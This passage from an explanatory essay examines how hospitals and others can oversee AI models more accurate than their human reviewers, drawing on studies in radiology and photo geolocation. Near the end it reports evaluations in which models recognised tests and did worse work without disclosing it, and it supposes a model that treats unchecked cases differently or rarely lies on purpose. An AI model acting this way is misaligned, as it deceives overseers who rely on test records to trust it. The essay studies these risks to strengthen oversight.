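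Still, the larger study shows that a less sensitive reader can find many aneurysms that a more sensitive AI misses. The published figures imply that when only the radiologist reported an aneurysm, the radiologist was right in about 30 of 41 cases. An overseer who always sided with the AI would have missed those 30 or so aneurysms. The sensible policy is to take a second look at anything either one reports, provided that the second look can establish whether the finding is real.

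People are therefore most useful to a more accurate model when they find cases that the model misses, have information that the model lacks, or can verify a finding once the model has flagged it. In radiology, this information might be the patient's history, and in geolocation it might be that the photographer was in Chile that week.

### Ways to divide the reading

A hospital can use the same model and the same radiologists in several ways.

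| Arrangement | What people read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: the reader sees its answer from the start | Every case | The reader adopts the AI's mistakes |
| Human first: the reader records an answer, then sees the AI's | Every case, with a second look at some | The reader sticks to a wrong answer |
| The AI clears low-risk cases | The remaining cases | Nobody sees a disease that the AI confidently clears |
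| The AI decides all clear cases, positive and negative | Only uncertain cases | Nobody catches confident mistakes, and people get the hardest cases |

The AI-first arrangement probably carries the greatest risk of over-reliance. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that this arrangement involves the most interaction between AI and radiologist, and recommends testing how different readers respond before using it. Aidoc is developing a product called First Read that extends the arrangement to whole reports. It interprets the scan and drafts the report, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). A radiologist editing such a draft might correct its errors but miss findings it omits.

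If the radiologist reads first, the hospital can record their judgment before they see the AI's answer, and later calculate how many errors they corrected and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones. But reading first saves no time, and it doesn't prevent the mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues identified. In one of their three designs, radiologists always read without the AI before reading with it, and the main results did not depend on the order.

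A version that takes less work is to show radiologists the AI's answer only when it suggests they have missed something. Yao and Chae discuss a French study of this approach, in which an AI rechecks mammograms that the screening programme has classified as normal or benign. The AI can lead radiologists to add suspicious findings but not to drop them. This suits a task like finding aneurysms, where radiologists and the AI each catch some that the other misses, but every false alarm requires a further look.

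The other two arrangements save more time by leaving some cases to the AI alone. Suppose the model with 95 per cent accuracy reads 1,000 cases. It is confident on 800 and gets 792 right, and it is uncertain on 200 and gets 158 right (79 per cent). If reviewers decide the 200 uncertain cases without seeing its answers, the total depends on how accurate they are on those cases:

| Reviewers' accuracy on the uncertain cases | Total right out of 1,000 |
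|---|---|
| 85% | 962 |
| 79% | 950 |
| 70% | 932 |

Reviewers help only if they are more accurate than the model on the cases that are hard for it. If people do even worse on those cases, referring the cases to them lowers accuracy. The handover index in RadLE 2.0 measures whether a model refers the right cases, but a hospital also needs to know how accurate its own staff are on those cases.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out which chest X-rays should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. The best policy rarely showed radiologists the prediction. When missing a disease was very costly, the policy involved radiologists in about half the cases, mostly without the prediction. When a missed disease cost less than $100, it left almost every case to the AI. The calculation covers one finding at a time, so it can't simply be applied to an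 X-ray that might show several.

If radiologists could correctly combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment, the best policy would send them many more cases with the prediction attached. The argument for having people and AI work separately therefore depends on mistakes that training might reduce. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

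Dividing the work can also change how radiologists read. The Norwegian researchers' proposal would send them about 30 per cent of screening examinations, containing about 97 per cent of the cancers found at screening. Cancer would then be about three times as common in the examinations they read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold in response. Their sensitivity and specificity may therefore change, so a hospital should measure both again. This applies less to MASAI, where at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

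### Loss of skill

All these calculations treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but people may get worse at a task when an AI does much of it for them. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. The Decoder reports that among doctors who regularly used AI, the detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a relative drop of about a fifth.

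The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. The patients examined without AI may have had fewer growths to find, for example because doctors had started using AI for the patients they were most worried about. Heavier workloads could also have lowered detection. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it on similar patients.

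Even a modest loss of skill could remove the benefit of human review. In the example of 1,000 cases, reviewers who are right on 85 per cent of the uncertain ones add 12 correct answers. If their accuracy fell by six points, to 79 per cent, they would add none. The hospital might not notice, because it would still get as many correct answers as the model gives alone. The loss of skill would become obvious only when the model was unavailable or began to fail.

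Reviewers don't inevitably lose their skill, and competing against a model, as Radu Casapu did, may even improve it. But competing is active practice, unlike approving a model's answers. A hospital that relies on human reviewers could have them regularly read cases without AI and compare their answers with biopsies or later diagnoses. This would keep them in practice and show whether their accuracy was falling. The cases should include ordinary ones as well as uncertain ones, because reviewers who see only cases that are difficult for the model may lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like.

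## Overseeing a model whose answers cannot be checked one by one

Once a model is more accurate than its reviewers, reviewing every answer can do more harm than good. A convincing explanation doesn't guarantee a right answer, either. An overseer therefore needs evidence about the model's answers as a group. Methods for getting this evidence differ in how many true answers they require, from many to almost none.

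| Method | Facts it needs from outside the model | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome sampling | True answers for a random sample of cases | Rare errors |
| Calibration monitoring | True answers for some cases at each level of confidence | Confident errors too few to shift the average |
| Consistency tests | A rule linking the answers to two cases | Errors that the model repeats |
| Cross-checking by other models | None for the case in question | Errors that the models share |
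| Debate | None for the case in question | False claims that the judge can't check |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels from a weaker source, some of them wrong | Mistakes that the strong model learns from the labels |

### Checking a random sample against outcomes

The overseer takes a random sample of the model's answers, establishes the correct answer in each case, and counts the errors. If the model's error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. An overseer who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent, and three errors would raise it to about 2.6 per cent. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the overseer needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

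Postma and Ramalho's test for Bellingcat resembles an outcome sample, since they had the true locations of all 52 photographs. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the error rate was below about 6 per cent. The best models placed just over half of the photographs within 25 km, and a sample of 52 is large enough to show that they were far from perfect. The fast version of GeoSeer, a commercial tool, refused four photographs as unsuitable for geolocation. An overseer can count such refusals separately from errors, because a refusal gives nobody a wrong location to act on.

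In screening, a low overall error rate can be almost meaningless. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, a model that clears everybody is wrong in only 0.8 per cent of cases, and it has a 9 per cent chance of making no errors in a sample of 300. The overseer should therefore measure the share of cancers the model misses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this share is below 10 per cent, the overseer needs a sample with about 29 cancers, all of which the model catches. Finding that many cancers means following about 3,600 women, often for years.

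An overseer can estimate a model's error rate with fewer checks by checking a larger share of the answers that are likely to be wrong, as long as the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and clears 900, and the overseer follows up 50 from each group and finds ten wrong flags and one wrong clearance. Scaling each result up to its whole group gives an estimated 20 errors among the flagged and 18 among the cleared, or 3.8 per cent of all patients. Dividing the 11 errors by the 100 checks would give 11 per cent, which is too high because flagged patients make up half of the checks but only a tenth of all patients.

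### Monitoring calibration

If the model also gives its confidence, the overseer can use outcomes to learn which answers deserve more trust. Suppose it gives 95 per cent confidence for 200 answers and 180 are right. Its true accuracy at that confidence level is probably between 86 and 94 per cent, so the model is overconfident. The overseer can keep using it but should treat a stated 95 per cent as about 90 per cent.

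*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, points out that this relationship can change even when overall accuracy doesn't. It describes one system that updates the calibration error as each outcome arrives and raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. Another estimates calibration without outcomes, from patterns such as the average risk score of new patients. The second system can react sooner, but it relies on a link between those patterns and calibration that may also have changed.

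A hospital can make such monitoring a condition of use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that shows clinicians a model's output only if the model has a label giving its calibration, known failures and date of last revalidation. The label breaks results down by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and type of scan, because a model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident for one group.

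A vision-language model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it reasoned. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written reasoning and found that its confidence in what it saw hardly changed in roughly 64 to 73 per cent of comparisons. Training meant to improve calibration raised that share to between 70 and 79 per cent. The stated confidence could still be right on average, but only checking it against outcomes can establish that.

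An overseer can instead measure uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) used this measure to predict which answers about chest X-rays would change when the question was reworded. The AUC was about 0.91 on the kind of data the model had trained on and 0.83 on X-rays from elsewhere, so the predictions were less reliable on unfamiliar images, where an overseer most needs them.

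### Testing consistency

People can tell that two answers contradict each other without knowing the right one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) based a general method on this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for a rule that anyone can verify, such as that a country's chance of winning the World Cup can't exceed its chance of getting through the group stage. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them must be wrong.

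They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before rating a board reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A model can therefore be superhuman on average and still make occasional errors that a beginner could recognise.

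In perceptual tasks, a consistency rule might be that two photographs of the same street must get the same location, or that a mammogram and its mirror image must get the same verdict with left and right swapped. Contradictions give a minimum for the model's error. If 6 per cent of mammograms break the mirror rule, at least one of the two verdicts on each of them is wrong, so at least 3 per cent of all verdicts, original and mirrored, are wrong. If two guesses for the same street are 600 km apart, their average error is at least 300 km.

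*Image-based Geo-localization for Robotics* (Waheed, Ferrarini and colleagues, 2025) ran the street test on a GPT-4o model from May 2024. It used a public set of photographs from Tokyo and two unpublished sets from routes in the Italian towns of Casoni and Luzzara. Each place was photographed at different times of day.

| Place | Pairs of guesses within 25 km of each other | Guesses within 25 km of the true place |
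|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 98% | 97–100% |
| Casoni | 34% | 0–2% |
| Luzzara | 17% | 0% |

The low agreement in Italy would have warned an overseer who didn't know the true locations. But a third of the Casoni pairs agreed even though almost none of the guesses were right. Newer models would score better, but checking for agreement would still miss an error that a model repeats.

This weakness is serious in radiology. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested nine models on 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and reworded each question without changing its meaning. The rewording changed 3 to 37 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the dataset. Even so, the model whose answers change least may be a poor choice. A related paper, *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), describes a model that changed its answer for only 1.5 per cent of the questions in a Spanish dataset. For the other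 98.5 per cent, it gave the same answer with the X-ray removed. It was right 83 per cent of the time, mainly because 81 per cent of the correct answers were "yes" and it nearly always answered "yes". Its confidence did not reveal the problem either.

A model that gives the same answer without the image may still have used the image when it had it, since a correct guess from the text and a correct reading of the X-ray produce the same answer. Even so, Sadanandan and Behzadan's recommendation to run every consistency test without the image as well takes very little extra work to follow.

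The overseer can also make a change that *should* alter the answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite correct answer, the four systems that used the images changed 67 to 92 per cent of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, three of the four changed only 2 to 6 per cent. A hospital that looked only at the average across findings would miss that three of the systems barely used the image for atelectasis.

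### Comparing independent models

Models trained separately might make different mistakes, so a second model could catch the first one's errors. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. They compared the answers on 2,919 CT scans.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
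|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, because the detector was wrong about four times as often when at least one model disagreed with it as when none did. But all five models shared the error on 138 scans, so the check missed 23 per cent of the detector's 592 errors. Fang and colleagues instead emphasise that these were only about 4 per cent of scans.

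The errors were clearly not independent. If each of the five models had repeated the detector's errors 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would have done so on about 6 of the 592 scans. The shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. A sixth model with similar training would probably not help much with those errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this problem may grow. The simplest version of their measure is

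k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models are each right on 90 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 82 cases, and the second model catches nine of the first one's ten errors. If they agree on 94, k is 0.67 and the second model catches only three.

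Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models using a more detailed version, which also counts whether two models give the same wrong answer. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked 71 per cent of answers correct for a small model from its own family, and 67 per cent for a more accurate model from another developer.

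These were text questions and older models, so the trend may not hold for images. The study by Gurram and colleagues gives some reason to worry that it does, since all nine commercial models they tested kept reporting lesions that had been edited out. An overseer should measure how often two models fail together on cases with known answers before counting their agreement as evidence. For a geolocation model, a checker trained on different photographs and using a different method is probably more useful than a slightly better one from the same developer.

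### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In a debate, models argue about an answer in front of a judge who could not have produced it. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on coding and logic problems. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score (an average of F1 for right and wrong answers) by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

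In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But a single critique, without further rounds of argument, gave most of the benefit, so the method takes little effort to try.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debate on questions about images. Two models that could see the image debated questions they disagreed on, and a text-only judge chose the answer. The weakest of the four debaters was right on 30.7 per cent of its disputed questions, while the judge was right on 59.3 per cent of them after the debates. For the strongest debater, the figures were 55.0 and 60.5 per cent. However, the judge reached 59.9 per cent after questioning that model alone, so adding an opponent raised its accuracy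 by only 0.6 percentage points. Results were worse when one debater was far more accurate than the other. The judge was a much larger model than the debaters, so its only disadvantage was that it could not see the images.

A human judge can see the image but may not be able to interpret it. If a critic objects that a signpost is missing, the judge can check the image. But if the two sides disagree about whether the texture of a pancreas is abnormal, and no radiologist can tell, the judge can only go by which side sounds better.

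### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Researchers have also asked whether a superhuman model could learn from human labels without copying human mistakes. They simulate this by training a strong model on labels from a weak one. The usual measure is the share of the gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model).

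In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a weak model correctly classified 54.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs. A strong model reached 66.8 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 74.5 per cent when trained on true labels. Training on the weak model's labels therefore closed about 61 per cent of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's accuracy with true labels.

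The method barely worked on pathology slides from hospitals the weak model had not trained on. The weak model scored 66.9 per cent. The strong model scored 67.8 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 97.9 per cent when trained on true labels, so the method closed only 3 per cent of the gap between 66.9 and 97.9. Jeon and colleagues raised this to about a fifth by combining three weak models and learning which to trust. On a set of satellite images, the strong model trained with the basic method did slightly worse than the weak one.

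One reason for such failures is that the strong model copies the weak model's errors. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* that standard training methods often fitted the weak labels so closely that the strong model performed little better than the weak one. Goel and colleagues found that the strong model improved less when the two models already made similar mistakes. Radiologists' errors may be especially easy to copy because they follow patterns that a strong model could learn.

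All these experiments measured success against true labels. An overseer without such labels could train a model in the same way but wouldn't know whether the result was like the one for the photographs or the one for the pathology slides.

### When does a good record justify trust?

An overseer who relies on a model's record is making an argument with three premises:

1. The checked cases are a fair sample of the cases in which people will rely on the model.
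2. Conditions stay the same after the check.
3. The model acts alike whether or not somebody is testing it.

If all three hold, the error rate on unchecked answers should be close to the rate in the sample. Any particular answer could still be wrong. At an error rate of 1 per cent, someone who accepts 10,000 answers should expect about 100 mistakes.

A randomly selected sample can still be biased if some of its cases never get an outcome. Suppose outcomes arrive for 60 per cent of patients, and the model is wrong on 1 per cent of these but on 10 per cent of the others. Its true error rate is 4.6 per cent, but the recorded rate is 1 per cent. Even a sample that is fair overall can contain too few cases from a small group to reveal much about it. If scans from an old machine make up 2 per cent of cases and the model is wrong on a fifth of them, a sample of 300 cases will contain about six such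 scans, and the model has a 26 per cent chance of getting all six right.

**Stable conditions.** A model's past accuracy may not hold when conditions change. A hospital may buy a new scanner, a developer may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, or users may change the task. *GeoContext* (2026) describes geolocation models that rely on location hints from the user and confirm false claims about where a photograph was taken. A good record on photographs without hints therefore doesn't show how accurate a model will be when a user suggests a location.

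Continued sampling can detect a change in the model's error rate, but slowly. Suppose the overseer checks 100 answers a month and raises an alarm at four or more errors. With an error rate of 1 per cent, false alarms occur in about 2 per cent of months. If the rate triples, the alarm has a 35 per cent chance of going off each month, so detection takes about three months on average. If each outcome takes two years to arrive, the overseer learns of the problem more than two years after it began.

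**The premise that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use** is fairly safe for a specialised model that turns a mammogram into a score, provided that the test images resemble those from the clinic. It is much less safe for general models. Evaluations in 2026 found models that recognised tests, and some that did worse work without disclosing it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

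None of this shows that models locate photographs differently in tests. But a benchmark prompt that asks for coordinates in a fixed format is easy for a model to recognise as a test, so a benchmark score is weak evidence that the model answers the same way in ordinary use. The overseer can get better evidence by randomly choosing which answers to check after the model has given them in ordinary use, because nothing in the requests then shows which answers will be checked.

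That remedy can fail in two ways. If some kinds of case never get an outcome, a model might still learn to recognise them and treat them differently. Sampling is also poor at catching rare misconduct. If a model deliberately gave a false answer once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 300 would have a 3 per cent chance of including one.

### When checking is easier than finding

Geolocation gives some reason for optimism, because people can check a precise guess that they could not have made themselves. A guess within 1 km of the right place narrows the search from the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land to about 3. An investigator can compare the photograph with maps and satellite images of that area, looking for the same roofs, road junctions or ridge line. If the guess is only within 25 km, the area is nearly 2,000 square kilometres, and the work is much harder.

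People checked locations this way long before AI. Talreja and colleagues give the example of Frederick Cook, who offered a photograph in 1906 as proof that he had climbed Denali. Investigators later matched the photograph to a different mountain, which discredited his claim.

A close match on several independent details is strong evidence. A failed match is weaker evidence, since the satellite image may be old or the building gone, and many places have no street-level photographs. A second model asked to make the comparison may falsely confirm the first one's answer, given the false confirmations in *GeoContext*. It would be safer to ask the second model for a location without revealing that answer.

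In radiology, checking an answer is easier than finding it mainly when the model points to something visible. A radiologist who has overlooked a small aneurysm may recognise it once the AI marks the artery. If nobody can see a cancer on the scan, the overseer has no equivalent of the map used to check geolocation answers, and usually has to wait for the outcome.

A negative result is also harder to check than a positive one. When a model flags a tumour in the left breast, the radiologist knows where to look, but checking that a mammogram shows no tumour takes as much work as reading it from the start. This is one reason why a hospital should be more cautious about letting a model clear patients on its own than about letting it flag them. Geolocation doesn't have this problem, because every guess names a place to check.

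### Tasks with a late answer or none

Many of the decisions people may want to hand to AI can't be checked against a biopsy or coordinates. Some answers can be checked only years later, such as whether a drug will prevent heart attacks over 20 years. Overseers can partly get around the delay by testing the model on old cases with known outcomes, as the Mayo Clinic researchers did with CT scans taken before a cancer diagnosis. This works for a specialised model whose training data the tester controls, but a general model's training data may already include the outcomes. Old cases may also differ from new ones.

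Other questions, such as whether a legal argument is fair or a research plan is wise, may never have a factual answer. Neither outcome sampling nor calibration works for these, because no event can show whether an answer given with 80 per cent confidence was right.

Consistency tests are better suited to answers that cannot be checked one by one. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether defendants should get bail, and it sometimes became more willing to grant bail when they added crimes to the defendant's record. Such a test can reveal an error even when no one knows the right decision, but a consistently unfair model would pass it.

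Overseers can also use critics and debate on tasks without a factual answer, after first trying them on tasks that have one. In geolocation, for example, an overseer can count how often a critic helps a non-expert reject a wrong guess. The same critic may not help someone judge a research plan, because a criticism of the plan may be as hard to assess as the plan itself. Elasky and colleagues describe the transfer of their results to such tasks as a hypothesis that still needs testing.
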